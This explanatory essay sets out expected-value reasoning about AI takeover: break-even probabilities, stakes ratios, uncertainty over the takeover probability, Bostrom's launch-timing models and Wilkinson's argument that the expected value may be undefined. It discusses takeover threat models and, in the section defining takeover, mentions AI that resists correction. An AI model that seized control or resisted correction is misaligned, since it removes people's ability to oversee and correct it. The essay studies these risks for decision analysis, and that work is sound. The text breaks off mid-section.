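# Expected-value reasoning when the probability of AI takeover is unknown

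## What is being compared, and how the break-even probability is found

Expected-value reasoning about AI takeover is a way of deciding whether to build more capable AI, which might bring great benefits or end human control of the world. For each policy, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the policy with the higher total. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate, especially the probability of a takeover, which nobody knows how to measure.

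By late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing in public about how fast to develop AI. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to Landymore, in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the same day for a "speed limit" on AI development and put off the first stage of training the company's next model by at least six weeks. Workers at the leading companies had called for a slowdown in July (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*,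 2026). The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further and propose a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that for people now alive even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

The choice can be reduced to two policies. Going ahead means developing the more capable AI now, and holding back means delaying or forgoing it.

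### What counts as a takeover

Here, an AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. This follows Bales (2024), *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, which defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. Bales sets aside two related dangers. The first is that a group of people might use AI to seize power, which would disempower everyone else but leave humans in charge. The second is that AI might spread into so many areas of life that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or steer, even though no AI system has seized power.

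Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that matter to them. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. One kind can occur without another. For example, an AI system that paid people for their labour might direct what they do all day and still leave them able to live well. Disenfranchisement fits "decisive control over the world" best, and it would be complete even if daily life stayed comfortable. How bad a takeover is therefore depends a good deal on which kinds of disempowerment it brings.

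A takeover is also different from human extinction. Extinction would presumably end human influence, but humans could lose their influence and survive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, roughly estimates that if a takeover happens, about half of the people then alive die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction is about 25%. The notes stress that these estimates are very speculative. Even so, treating takeover and extinction as the same event is a strong assumption that needs to be defended.

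Other writers use "takeover" more broadly. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner also count cases where people voluntarily hand their decisions to AI for the sake of efficiency, and in their scheme the best future follows a takeover by AI that shares human goals. Their probability of "doom" (extinction or permanent disempowerment) combines guesses at four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they are right at first, that the AI later resists correction. If each is set at one half, the probability of takeover is 25% and the probability of doom is about 19%. The doom figure is closer to takeover as defined here. Using a "takeover probability" from another work therefore requires checking which of the two it refers to.

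The takeover probability, *p*, also has no definite meaning until someone specifies a policy and a period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how states might verify restraint on AI, uses an illustrative scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. The study does not offer these figures as estimates. In this scenario the policy lowers the risk by about 35 percentage points, so "the chance of AI catastrophe" is incomplete unless it specifies the policy. In what follows, *p* is the chance of a takeover if the world goes ahead.

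### Expected value, with an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected value (philosophers usually say "expected utility") with the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Since 5 is greater than 4, the walker should take the umbrella.

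The advice can reverse when the values change, even if the forecast and the order of the outcomes stay the same. If staying dry without the umbrella is worth 8, taking the umbrella 4, and getting wet 2, then leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which beats 4. The advice changes because the gaps between the values have changed. In the first version, leaving the umbrella could gain 5 or lose 5 compared with taking it, so it was the better choice only if the chance of rain was below 50%. In the second, it could gain 4 or lose 2, so it was the better choice up to a 67% chance of rain.

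The same holds for statements about AI that only rank outcomes. Altman and Brockman wrote that forgoing superintelligence altogether would be better than losing human control to it, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). This ranking doesn't establish what chance of a takeover would be low enough to accept, which we need to know to judge a policy of building smarter AI under safeguards.

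### The break-even probability

Holding back plays the part of the umbrella. Give it the value 0. Let a safe success be better than holding back by an amount *G*, the gain, and let a takeover be worse than holding back by an amount *L*, the loss. Going ahead leads to success with probability 1 − *p* and to takeover with probability *p*, so

expected value of going ahead = (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

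Going ahead is the better policy when this exceeds 0, that is, when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *G* > *p* × (*G* + *L*), and dividing by *G* + *L* gives the condition

*p* < *p\** = *G* / (*G* + *L*) = 1 / (1 + *L*/*G*).

The break-even probability, *p\**, is the probability of takeover at which going ahead and holding back have the same expected value. Going ahead has the higher expected value below *p\**, and holding back does above it. The derivation assumes that *G* and *L* are both positive, meaning that success would be better than holding back and a takeover would be worse. If either assumption failed, there would be no trade-off between the two options.

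The same formula is well known in the theory of medical decision-making, although doctors have not widely used it in practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a model by Pauker and Kassirer for a physician who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Treatment is right when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment corresponds to holding back, because both are precautions that help if the danger is real and waste something if it is not.

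*G* and *L* enter the formula only through their ratio, *L*/*G*, called the stakes ratio. Nobody has to value the future of humanity in dollars, life-years or any other unit, because multiplying every value by a thousand doesn't change the ratio. Setting the value of holding back at 0 also doesn't assume that holding back is worthless or safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that adding a constant to all the values, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which option has the higher expected value.

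The break-even probability does depend on how the value of holding back compares with the values of the other two outcomes. On a second scale, a takeover is 0 and a safe success is 100. If holding back is worth 90, going ahead can gain 10 or lose 90, so the stakes ratio is 9 and *p\** is 10%. If holding back is worth only 3, going ahead can gain 97 or lose 3, and *p\** is 97%. In general, *p\** is the difference in value between success and holding back, divided by the difference between success and takeover.

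| Stakes ratio *L*/*G* | Value of holding back (takeover = 0, success = 100) | Break-even probability *p\** |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3 | 97% |
| 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 9 | 90 | 10% |
| 99 | 99 | 1% |
| 356 | 99.7 | 0.28% |

The top and bottom rows come from published work. The top row uses Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies with and without superintelligence, and the bottom row uses one setting of Growiec and Prettner's model of economic growth under extinction risk. Neither result depends on a forecast of *p*. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict the probability of doom and instead ask how high a probability a benevolent planner would tolerate. Because *p\** can be calculated without knowing *p*, two people can agree on one and disagree about the other, and it helps to know which one they disagree about.

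Much of the disagreement over analogies is about the middle column, which is how good life is, and how long it lasts, if the more capable AI never comes. Critics of the AI companies compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a heart patient's decision about a dangerous operation. A roulette player has a life to lose and almost nothing to gain, so the stakes ratio is enormous and hardly any risk is acceptable. The patient will probably die within months without surgery, so there is little to lose, and even a very dangerous operation can be worthwhile. Both analogies fit the formula, but they assume different values for the middle column.

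Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the threshold formula treats probabilities and values as independent, and that it fails when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, because the event is then counted twice. A similar mistake is possible with takeover. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20%, and the chance of extinction if it happens is one in four, so the probability of extinction is 5%. If *L* is the average loss over all takeovers, including those that people survive, it should be multiplied by 20%. Multiplying it by 5% discounts for survival twice and understates the expected loss by a factor of four.

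### When the comparison gives no answer

So far *p* has been a single number, but the evidence may support only a range, for example 5% to 30%. The guesses at the probability of doom that Growiec and Prettner collect run much wider, from under 0.01% to over 95%. If the stakes ratio is 9 and values are measured in units of the gain, going ahead is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 at the bottom of the example range, which is better than holding back. At the top it is worth 0.70 − 0.30 × 9 = −2, which is much worse. The break-even probability of 10% falls inside the range, and the evidence does not show whether *p* is above or below it. A comparison is inconclusive when the preferred policy changes within the range of values that the evidence allows.

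An inconclusive comparison differs from a tie, where it makes no difference which policy one picks. Here the wrong pick could lead to a loss of half the gain or twice the gain, but we don't know which pick is wrong.

With other stakes, the same ignorance about *p* doesn't affect the decision. At a stakes ratio of 0.03, the break-even probability is 97%, so going ahead has the higher expected value for every *p* between 5% and 30%. At a ratio of 356, the break-even probability is 0.28%, so holding back has the higher expected value across the same range. The choice stays open only when the ratio is between about 2.3 and 19. Whether a vague probability is good enough for a firm decision therefore depends on how the outcomes are valued, and two people who accept the same forecasts and reason without error can each be certain of opposite policies.

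A definite answer therefore requires evidence or argument about four things. The first is the probability of takeover under a stated policy and over a stated period. The second is the gain, which depends on what a safe success would bring that holding back would not, whether longer lives, greater wealth or protection from other dangers. The third is the loss, which depends on what AI systems would do with control and how good the future would have been without them. The fourth is whose gains and losses count, which forecasting can't settle. Bostrom's 97% figure assumes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts possible future generations, which makes extinction a far larger loss than forty years of remaining life. Even among those who count, a given harm may or may not be judged equally bad whichever population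 suffers it. Giving the losers from a takeover half the weight of the winners from a success would lower the stakes ratio from 9 to 4.5, for example, and raise the break-even probability from 10% to 18%.

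## The mathematical conditions for a definite answer

Not knowing the takeover probability *p* does not by itself prevent expected-value reasoning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the AI industry's figures for the probability of doom have no data behind them, including an estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science of more than 10% within a decade. The criticism is fair if someone presents such a figure as a measurement. But expected-value reasoning needs only a degree of belief, and a person with little data can spread that belief over many possible values of *p*.

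### Averaging over an unknown probability

*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) uses the failure of nuclear power plants as an example to show how to act when a probability is itself uncertain. Someone who must decide once, with no further information to come, should use the mean of the distribution of possible probabilities, not the median. For AI takeover, the expected value of going ahead is *G* − *p* × (*G* + *L*), where *p* is the probability of takeover, *G* is the gain if it doesn't happen, and *L* is the loss if it does. This formula is linear in *p*, so its average over several values of *p* equals its value at the average *p*. A person who thinks 5% and 30% equally likely should therefore act as if *p* were 17.5%, provided that *G* and *L* are the same in both cases.

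If *G* and *L* are also uncertain, but independent of *p*, their means are enough too, but each must be averaged before dividing. Suppose *G* is 1 and *L* is equally likely to be 1 or 19. The mean loss is 10, so the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9%. Averaging the break-even probabilities for the two cases (50% and 5%) instead gives 27.5%, which is about three times too high.

The choice of average can also change the decision. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people about six steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe, such as whether safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. Bates drew one answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which is not very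 sensitive to a minority of very high results. A commenter pointed out in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* that the ordinary mean of the same results is 9.65%. If the break-even probability is 5%, expected-value reasoning favours going ahead with the geometric mean but holding back with the ordinary mean.

The commenter defended the ordinary mean with a bet. A button pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so pressing the button is worth 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which would imply an average loss of about $11. Anyone who refused many such bets on that basis would give up an average of $5 per bet.

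Bates replied that any single figure leaves out the spread, and had earlier compared relying on means to stocking a shop with trousers that have 1.97 legs, the human average. The spread matters if someone can learn more before choosing. Suppose the stakes ratio is 9, so that *p\** is 10%, and *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 39%. The mean is 20%, so holding back is better without more information. If research could reveal the true figure, there would be an even chance of finding that *p* is 1%, in which case going ahead is worth 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90. The research is therefore worth up to 0.45, almost half of the gain from a safe success. If *p* were known to be 20%, the research would be worth nothing. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that describing the uncertainty about a probability has no value when nobody can learn more before a final choice.

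Howard also showed that the mean is not enough for repeated trials. Suppose ten new AI systems are launched, each with the same unknown chance of takeover. If that chance is known to be 10%, humanity keeps control through all ten launches with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the chance is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the mean is still 10%, but humanity keeps control with probability 55%, because there is a 50% chance that the launches carry no risk. The mean is therefore safe to use only if *p* covers the whole policy over its whole period, rather than a single launch.

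These rules presuppose a distribution, and building one from other people's forecasts takes judgement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe is not the same event as takeover, but the figures can stand in for *p* here. If each group has an even chance of being right, the mean is about 10%. With a break-even probability of 5%, holding back is better for anyone who gives the concerned group more than about one chance in four of being right. The same forecasts can also be treated as noisy readings of one quantity. Several people in the discussion of Bates's essay, including the critic of the headline figure, thought the geometric mean of the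 odds reasonable for that purpose. It gives 1.7%, which is below the break-even probability, so holding back is no longer better. Mathematics alone can't show which treatment fits a disagreement this wide.

### When the stakes change with the probability

Using the mean of *p* is safe only if the stakes don't vary with *p*. Suppose the gain is 1 and two cases are equally likely: a mild one, where takeover is improbable and not very bad, and a severe one, where it is more probable and much worse.

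| | *p* | *L* | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild case | 5% | 1 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Severe case | 30% | 7 | 0.70 − 2.10 = −1.40 |
| Average of the two values | | | −0.25 |
| Value worked out from the average *p* and *L* | 17.5% | 4 | 0.825 − 0.70 = +0.125 |

Going ahead looks better if we multiply the averages, but holding back is better under the correct calculation, which averages the products. The difference of 0.375 is the covariance of *p* and *L*, which measures how far they rise and fall together. In general, multiplying the averages overstates the value of going ahead by the covariance of *p* with *G* + *L*. If the 5% chance were paired with the loss of 7 and the 30% chance with the loss of 1, the averages would be unchanged, but going ahead would be worth +0.50.

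Either pattern could hold for AI. A system whose goals are far from human ones may be both more likely to seize control and worse to live under, which would make *p* and *L* rise together. But a reckless world may have a high chance of takeover and a short future even without one, which would make *L* smaller when *p* is high.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) found a mistake of this sort in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's published estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. They estimated the number of catastrophes per century and the number of future life-years at stake separately, then multiplied them. Thorstad objects that the two are strongly and inversely correlated, since a riskier future holds fewer expected lives. The original estimate assumed ten billion people living for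 another million years. If the chance of extinction from all causes is 20% in every century, the expected future is only about four centuries. In one version of the model, that raises the cost of each life-year saved from between $18 and $50 to between $7,100 and $20,000.

The same thing can happen inside *p* when it is a product of several steps. Suppose two steps must both occur, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The mean of the product is 25% if the two probabilities are independent, but 41% if they are always high together or low together. Bates combined answers from different respondents, which removes any correlation between the steps. The simulated mean may therefore be too low if people who worry about one step have good reason to worry about the others.

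### When holding back leaves some risk

The break-even formula treats holding back as a fixed and certain outcome. A delay, or a rule that makes development more careful, is different. It leads to the same two outcomes as going ahead, safe success or takeover, but with different probabilities and at some cost. Let *r* be the takeover probability that remains, and let *c* be the cost of the delay or the rule. If we measure value from takeover upwards, a safe success is worth *G* + *L*, and

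expected value of going ahead = (1 − *p*) × (*G* + *L*),

expected value of holding back = (1 − *r*) × (*G* + *L*) − *c*.

Subtracting one from the other, holding back is better when

(*p* − *r*) × (*G* + *L*) > *c*.

This test depends on the two risks only through their difference, *p* − *r*. If the value given up, *c*, is 2% of the difference in value between takeover and success, the policy is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than two percentage points, whether from 50% to 47% or from 5% to 2%. The break-even formula is the special case in which holding back removes the whole risk (*r* = 0) and gives up the whole gain (*c* = *G*).

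The two tests can seem to contradict each other, because the same values and probabilities can count against a ban and in favour of a slower, safer route. For example, a stakes ratio of 0.03 gives a break-even probability of 97%. In the illustrative scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government cap on risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. On a scale from 0 for takeover to 100 for success, a permanent ban that removed all the risk would gain 75 points but lose 97, so it would be a mistake. The cap would gain about 35 points, so it would be better than full speed as long as its drawbacks took away fewer points than that.

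A policy's benefit depends on *p* if the policy cuts the risk by a fraction. As Thorstad notes, a "20% reduction" can mean a relative cut, such as from 10% to 8%, or an absolute one, such as from 30% to 10%. A safeguard that halves the risk lowers it by ten percentage points if *p* is 20% but by only one if *p* is 2%.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, published in October 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argues from an absolute reduction in risk. Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he argues, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 multiplied by a world population of more than eight billion). The calculation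 doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, and Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be. But it assumes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the risk were 10% and mathematicians removed a thousandth of it, the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000.

The sum includes the value of success but not the chance of achieving it, because Gowers doesn't estimate how much mathematicians could reduce the risk. It also leaves out what would be given up, which for a small institute is mostly the other work its members could have done. Gowers reports Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, but a treaty would also delay the benefits of AI, and the delayed benefits would have to go on the other side of the inequality. The sum also omits takeovers that people survive and other dangers that might kill the same eight billion people.

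Including future generations would make the expected value of reducing the risk much larger but also harder to interpret. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that those lives are spread over a billion years, and all of them are at stake only if humanity survives that long. Even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving those ten million centuries requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century, whereas many estimates for this century are between 15% and 20%. Lowering the risk of extinction over the whole period by a millionth of a percentage point would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century. Preventing one catastrophe now would save only as many future lives as the remaining risks allow.

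### Choosing between two catastrophes

Some arguments for going ahead rest on the danger of doing without AI. More capable AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, for instance, so each policy carries a risk of disaster. Suppose going ahead leads to takeover with probability *p*, and a takeover is worse than a good outcome by *D*₁. Holding back leads to another catastrophe with probability *q*, which is worse than a good outcome by *D*₂. If the two policies are otherwise equally good, their expected losses are *p* × *D*₁ and *q* × *D*₂. Going ahead is better when *p* × *D*₁ < *q* × *D*₂, and dividing both sides by *q* × *D*₁ gives

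*p* / *q* < *D*₂ / *D*₁.

If the chance of takeover, *p*, is 10% and the chance of the other catastrophe, *q*, is 4%, going ahead is better only if the other catastrophe is more than 2.5 times as bad as a takeover. If each policy carries some risk of both disasters, *p* becomes how much going ahead raises the chance of takeover, and *q* becomes how much it lowers the chance of the other catastrophe.

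If the two catastrophes are equally bad, *D*₁ equals *D*₂, the right-hand side is 1, and the choice depends only on whether *p* or *q* is larger. In the example, holding back would then be the better choice, because 10% is greater than 4%. Treating the catastrophes as equally bad requires the equal-disvalue assumption, the premise that a given harm to one individual is equally bad whichever population that individual belongs to. It also requires that both catastrophes do the same harm to the same number of individuals. A takeover that most people survived and a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would not meet this second condition.

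### Conditions that settle the choice

A comparison can have a definite answer even when several of its inputs are unknown. The simplest case is a policy that does better at every value of *p*, the probability of takeover. Suppose a company could add a monitoring system that costs nothing and stops one takeover in ten. The risk falls from *p* to 0.9*p*, which is an improvement whatever *p* is. When the stakes are fixed, each policy's expected value is a straight line in *p*, so a policy that is better at both ends of the credible range is also better everywhere in between.

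When neither policy is better at every *p*, the evidence can still give a definite answer if the break-even probability lies outside the credible range of *p* for every reasonably defensible estimate of the stakes. Suppose *p* is between 1% and 4% and the stakes ratio is between 3 and 20. The break-even probability is then between 4.8% and 25%, so going ahead is better in every combination. If the ratio could be as high as 30, the break-even probability could be as low as 3.2%, which is within the range of *p*, and the comparison would be inconclusive. The answer might still be definite if *p* and the ratio were correlated. For example, if ratios above 20 were possible only when *p* is near 1%, going ahead would be better in every case that could occur.

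An unknown quantity also doesn't affect a comparison when it multiplies both sides, provided it is positive (a negative one would reverse the ranking). Two safety projects with the same budget might lower the risk of takeover by 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points. The first project is better whether the loss at stake is eight billion lives or 10¹⁶, because the size of the loss cancels. It doesn't cancel in a decision about whether to fund either project, because that requires comparing the unknown loss with a budget in dollars.

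The risk-difference test gives an answer without the level of *p* when a measure certainly lowers the risk and sacrifices little value. The sacrifice must be less than the smallest plausible reduction in risk multiplied by the smallest plausible value of *G* + *L*. A measure passes easily if it lowers the risk by at least half a percentage point and sacrifices a tenth of a percent of the difference in value between takeover and success. Modest safeguards fit this condition much better than a worldwide ban, which would lose a lot of value and whose effect on the risk may depend on who obeys it.

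### When the expected value is undefined

All of this assumes that *G* and *L* have averages. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that they may not, at least for people who accept three common claims: that a life matters equally whenever it is lived, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

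The problem is easiest to see in the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and loses that amount when *n* is even. The probability of needing *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the payoffs contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Added in that order, the terms approach 0.69. Adding two gains for every loss gives 1.04, and other orders can give any total, because the gains and the losses each add up to infinity. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value, even though every payoff is finite. Any gamble that includes a small chance of playing the Pasadena game has no expected value either.

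Nobody is likely to offer this game, and Wilkinson accepts that we may know enough to rule it out. The more serious argument concerns the distant future. Civilisation may spread to places so far apart that, as the universe expands, events in one cannot affect another. Extinction would then require a separate disaster in every place. If each settlement is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, the total amount of life has no finite average, because the probability of enormous totals does not fall fast enough to offset their size. In Wilkinson's simplified version, the Aquila game, each doubling of the possible value adds about 1.4 times as much to the expected value as the previous one. Future lives could on average be good or miserable, so the sum grows without limit in both directions.

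Wilkinson argues that any probability above zero for the model leaves the whole expected value undefined, and that we can't rule the model out because we don't know that growth must end or that a physical event could destroy life everywhere at once. A firm limit on the total value of the future would remove the problem in theory, but the expected value would then depend heavily on the limit. If the good futures outweigh the bad ones, raising the limit a hundredfold makes the expected value about ten times larger.

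Without an average for *G* or *L*, decisions about takeover have no break-even probability, and an unknown loss can't be cancelled because there is no number to cancel. Expected value theory alone then gives no reason to prefer a lower risk of extinction to a higher one. It also can't rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when the choice between them makes no difference to the future. Wilkinson calls this absurd and looks for a way to repair the theory.

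One remedy is to give extreme outcomes less weight than their size would suggest, as theories with bounded utility do. That restores a definite answer but gives up the claim that the best option has the highest expected value. Other philosophers have tried to keep that claim and add to it. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) argue against Mark Colyvan that the Pasadena game is well-posed, and suggest that further axioms about preference might determine its value.

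Colyvan later proposed comparing the worst outcome of one option with the worst outcome of the other, the median with the median, and so on up to the best. This correctly ranks saving a child's life above doing nothing when the distant future is the same either way. But it gives no answer when two options differ in humanity's chance of survival, which is the case at issue with AI. Kenny Easwaran proposed using the average that a player would almost certainly approach over a very large number of plays. The Pasadena game has such an average, but the Aquila game doesn't, because its results stay just as spread out however many times one plays. Alexander (2011) adds in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that such an average may be a very poor guide to the value of a single play, and humanity would face a takeover only once.

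Wilkinson's own proposal is to cut the same small share of probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculate the expected value of what remains, and take the limit as that share shrinks to zero. A perfectly symmetrical future gets the value 0. To compare two policies, Wilkinson applies the same cut to the differences between them at each position in their distributions. A higher chance of survival is then better if good futures are more likely than equally large bad ones. One drawback is that mixing two options with the same third option can change which of them ranks higher. Cutting both ends at the same rate may also seem arbitrary, but Wilkinson points out that unequal rates don't give symmetrical gambles the value one would expect.

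Under the repaired theory, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however slight, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. The cost *c* would no longer matter, and the choice between going ahead and holding back would depend only on which made a long and good future more likely. If the future is more likely to be bad, the ranking reverses and survival becomes the worse outcome. Wilkinson also acknowledges that even this method may fail with more complicated models of the future.

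## Economic and life-expectancy models of acceptable risk

In published models, the highest acceptable risk from advanced AI ranges from well under 1% to 97%. The models differ in how much better they assume a safe success would be than holding back.

Bostrom calculates an acceptable risk of 97% from the number of years that people now alive can expect to live. Growiec and Prettner base their figure of 0.28% on humanity's consumption, and in their main case extra consumption soon adds little to well-being. Both figures are for extinction, which is worse than a takeover that people survive.

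### Counting years of life

Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Superintelligence might allow medicine to hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below 97%.

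The general formula allows for differences in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. At a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If years after a success were twice as good as years now, the threshold would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because it is already close to 100%. Quality matters more when the gain in years is small. Bostrom also considers a case where superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people live for another 60 years instead of 40. The threshold is then 33%, or 67% if the years after a success are twice as good.

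Moderate medical progress without superintelligence would hardly change the 97% threshold. The threshold would fall to 50% only if ordinary medicine gave people 700 more years. Diminishing returns to extra years also have a modest effect. Few people would risk their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and Bostrom models this reluctance with a curve fitted to studies of how people value length of life. The middle version of that curve lowers the threshold to about 93% for the choice between 40 and 1,400 years.

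Discounting future years has a much larger effect. A person with a pure time preference values a year of life less the further off it is, and Bostrom's middle discount rate is 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

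Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, could be as high as 100%, since such an AI might not kill everyone. The threshold depends on how long the survivors live. Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity. If the other half live for 1,400 years, the average is 700 years. That is more than the 40 years people would otherwise expect, so even a 100% chance of takeover would be tolerable on this measure. If the survivors live only the usual 40 years, the threshold is 98.6%, close to the earlier figure.

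### Waiting while the risk falls

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of launching later. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk year by year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If the launch happens after *t* years, the expected number of remaining years is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁,

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

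Waiting a little longer saves some launches that would have failed, but about 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10% of the risk each year, this level is about 19%. It doesn't depend on the starting risk, which affects only how long the wait lasts. From a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and it raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. A 50% risk is therefore easily acceptable if the alternative is never to launch, but much too high if the alternative is to wait. The formula gives these delays for other cases:

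| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Delays are longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting adds little safety if research is very slow, and the work is finished soon if it is very fast.

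Discounting can make the best launch date later or earlier. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring count for less. But if life after success is twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the delay from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. Even with an infinitely good future, the best delay in this case would still be 3.6 years, because a better future also makes it more important not to fail.

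These figures are averages over people whose interests conflict. With the same falling risk and no discounting, someone who expects to live for another 70 years would do best to wait 14 years, while someone with five years left would do best to launch immediately at any risk up to 65%. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier dates, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the delay that is best for society.

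Bostrom's more detailed models divide the time before wide deployment into two stages, one before the dangerous system exists and a pause after it does. Researchers could learn much faster once they had the real system to study, so a pause is most valuable then. Bostrom sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of the scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and sometimes it is worth speeding up the first stage to reach the pause sooner.

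In another version, the developer doesn't know the risk and starts by treating seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely. The developer runs a safety test each time research has cut the risk by a further 20%. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. Such tests can't distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%, but repeated failures show that a system is very dangerous. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date, and it is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

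### When a pause lowers the risk

The timing model takes the rate of safety progress as given. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what happens when a regulator doesn't know that rate. The model separates state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from operating a system of a given ability and builds up for as long as the system runs. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system whose properties are still unknown, and depends on the size of the advance, not its speed.

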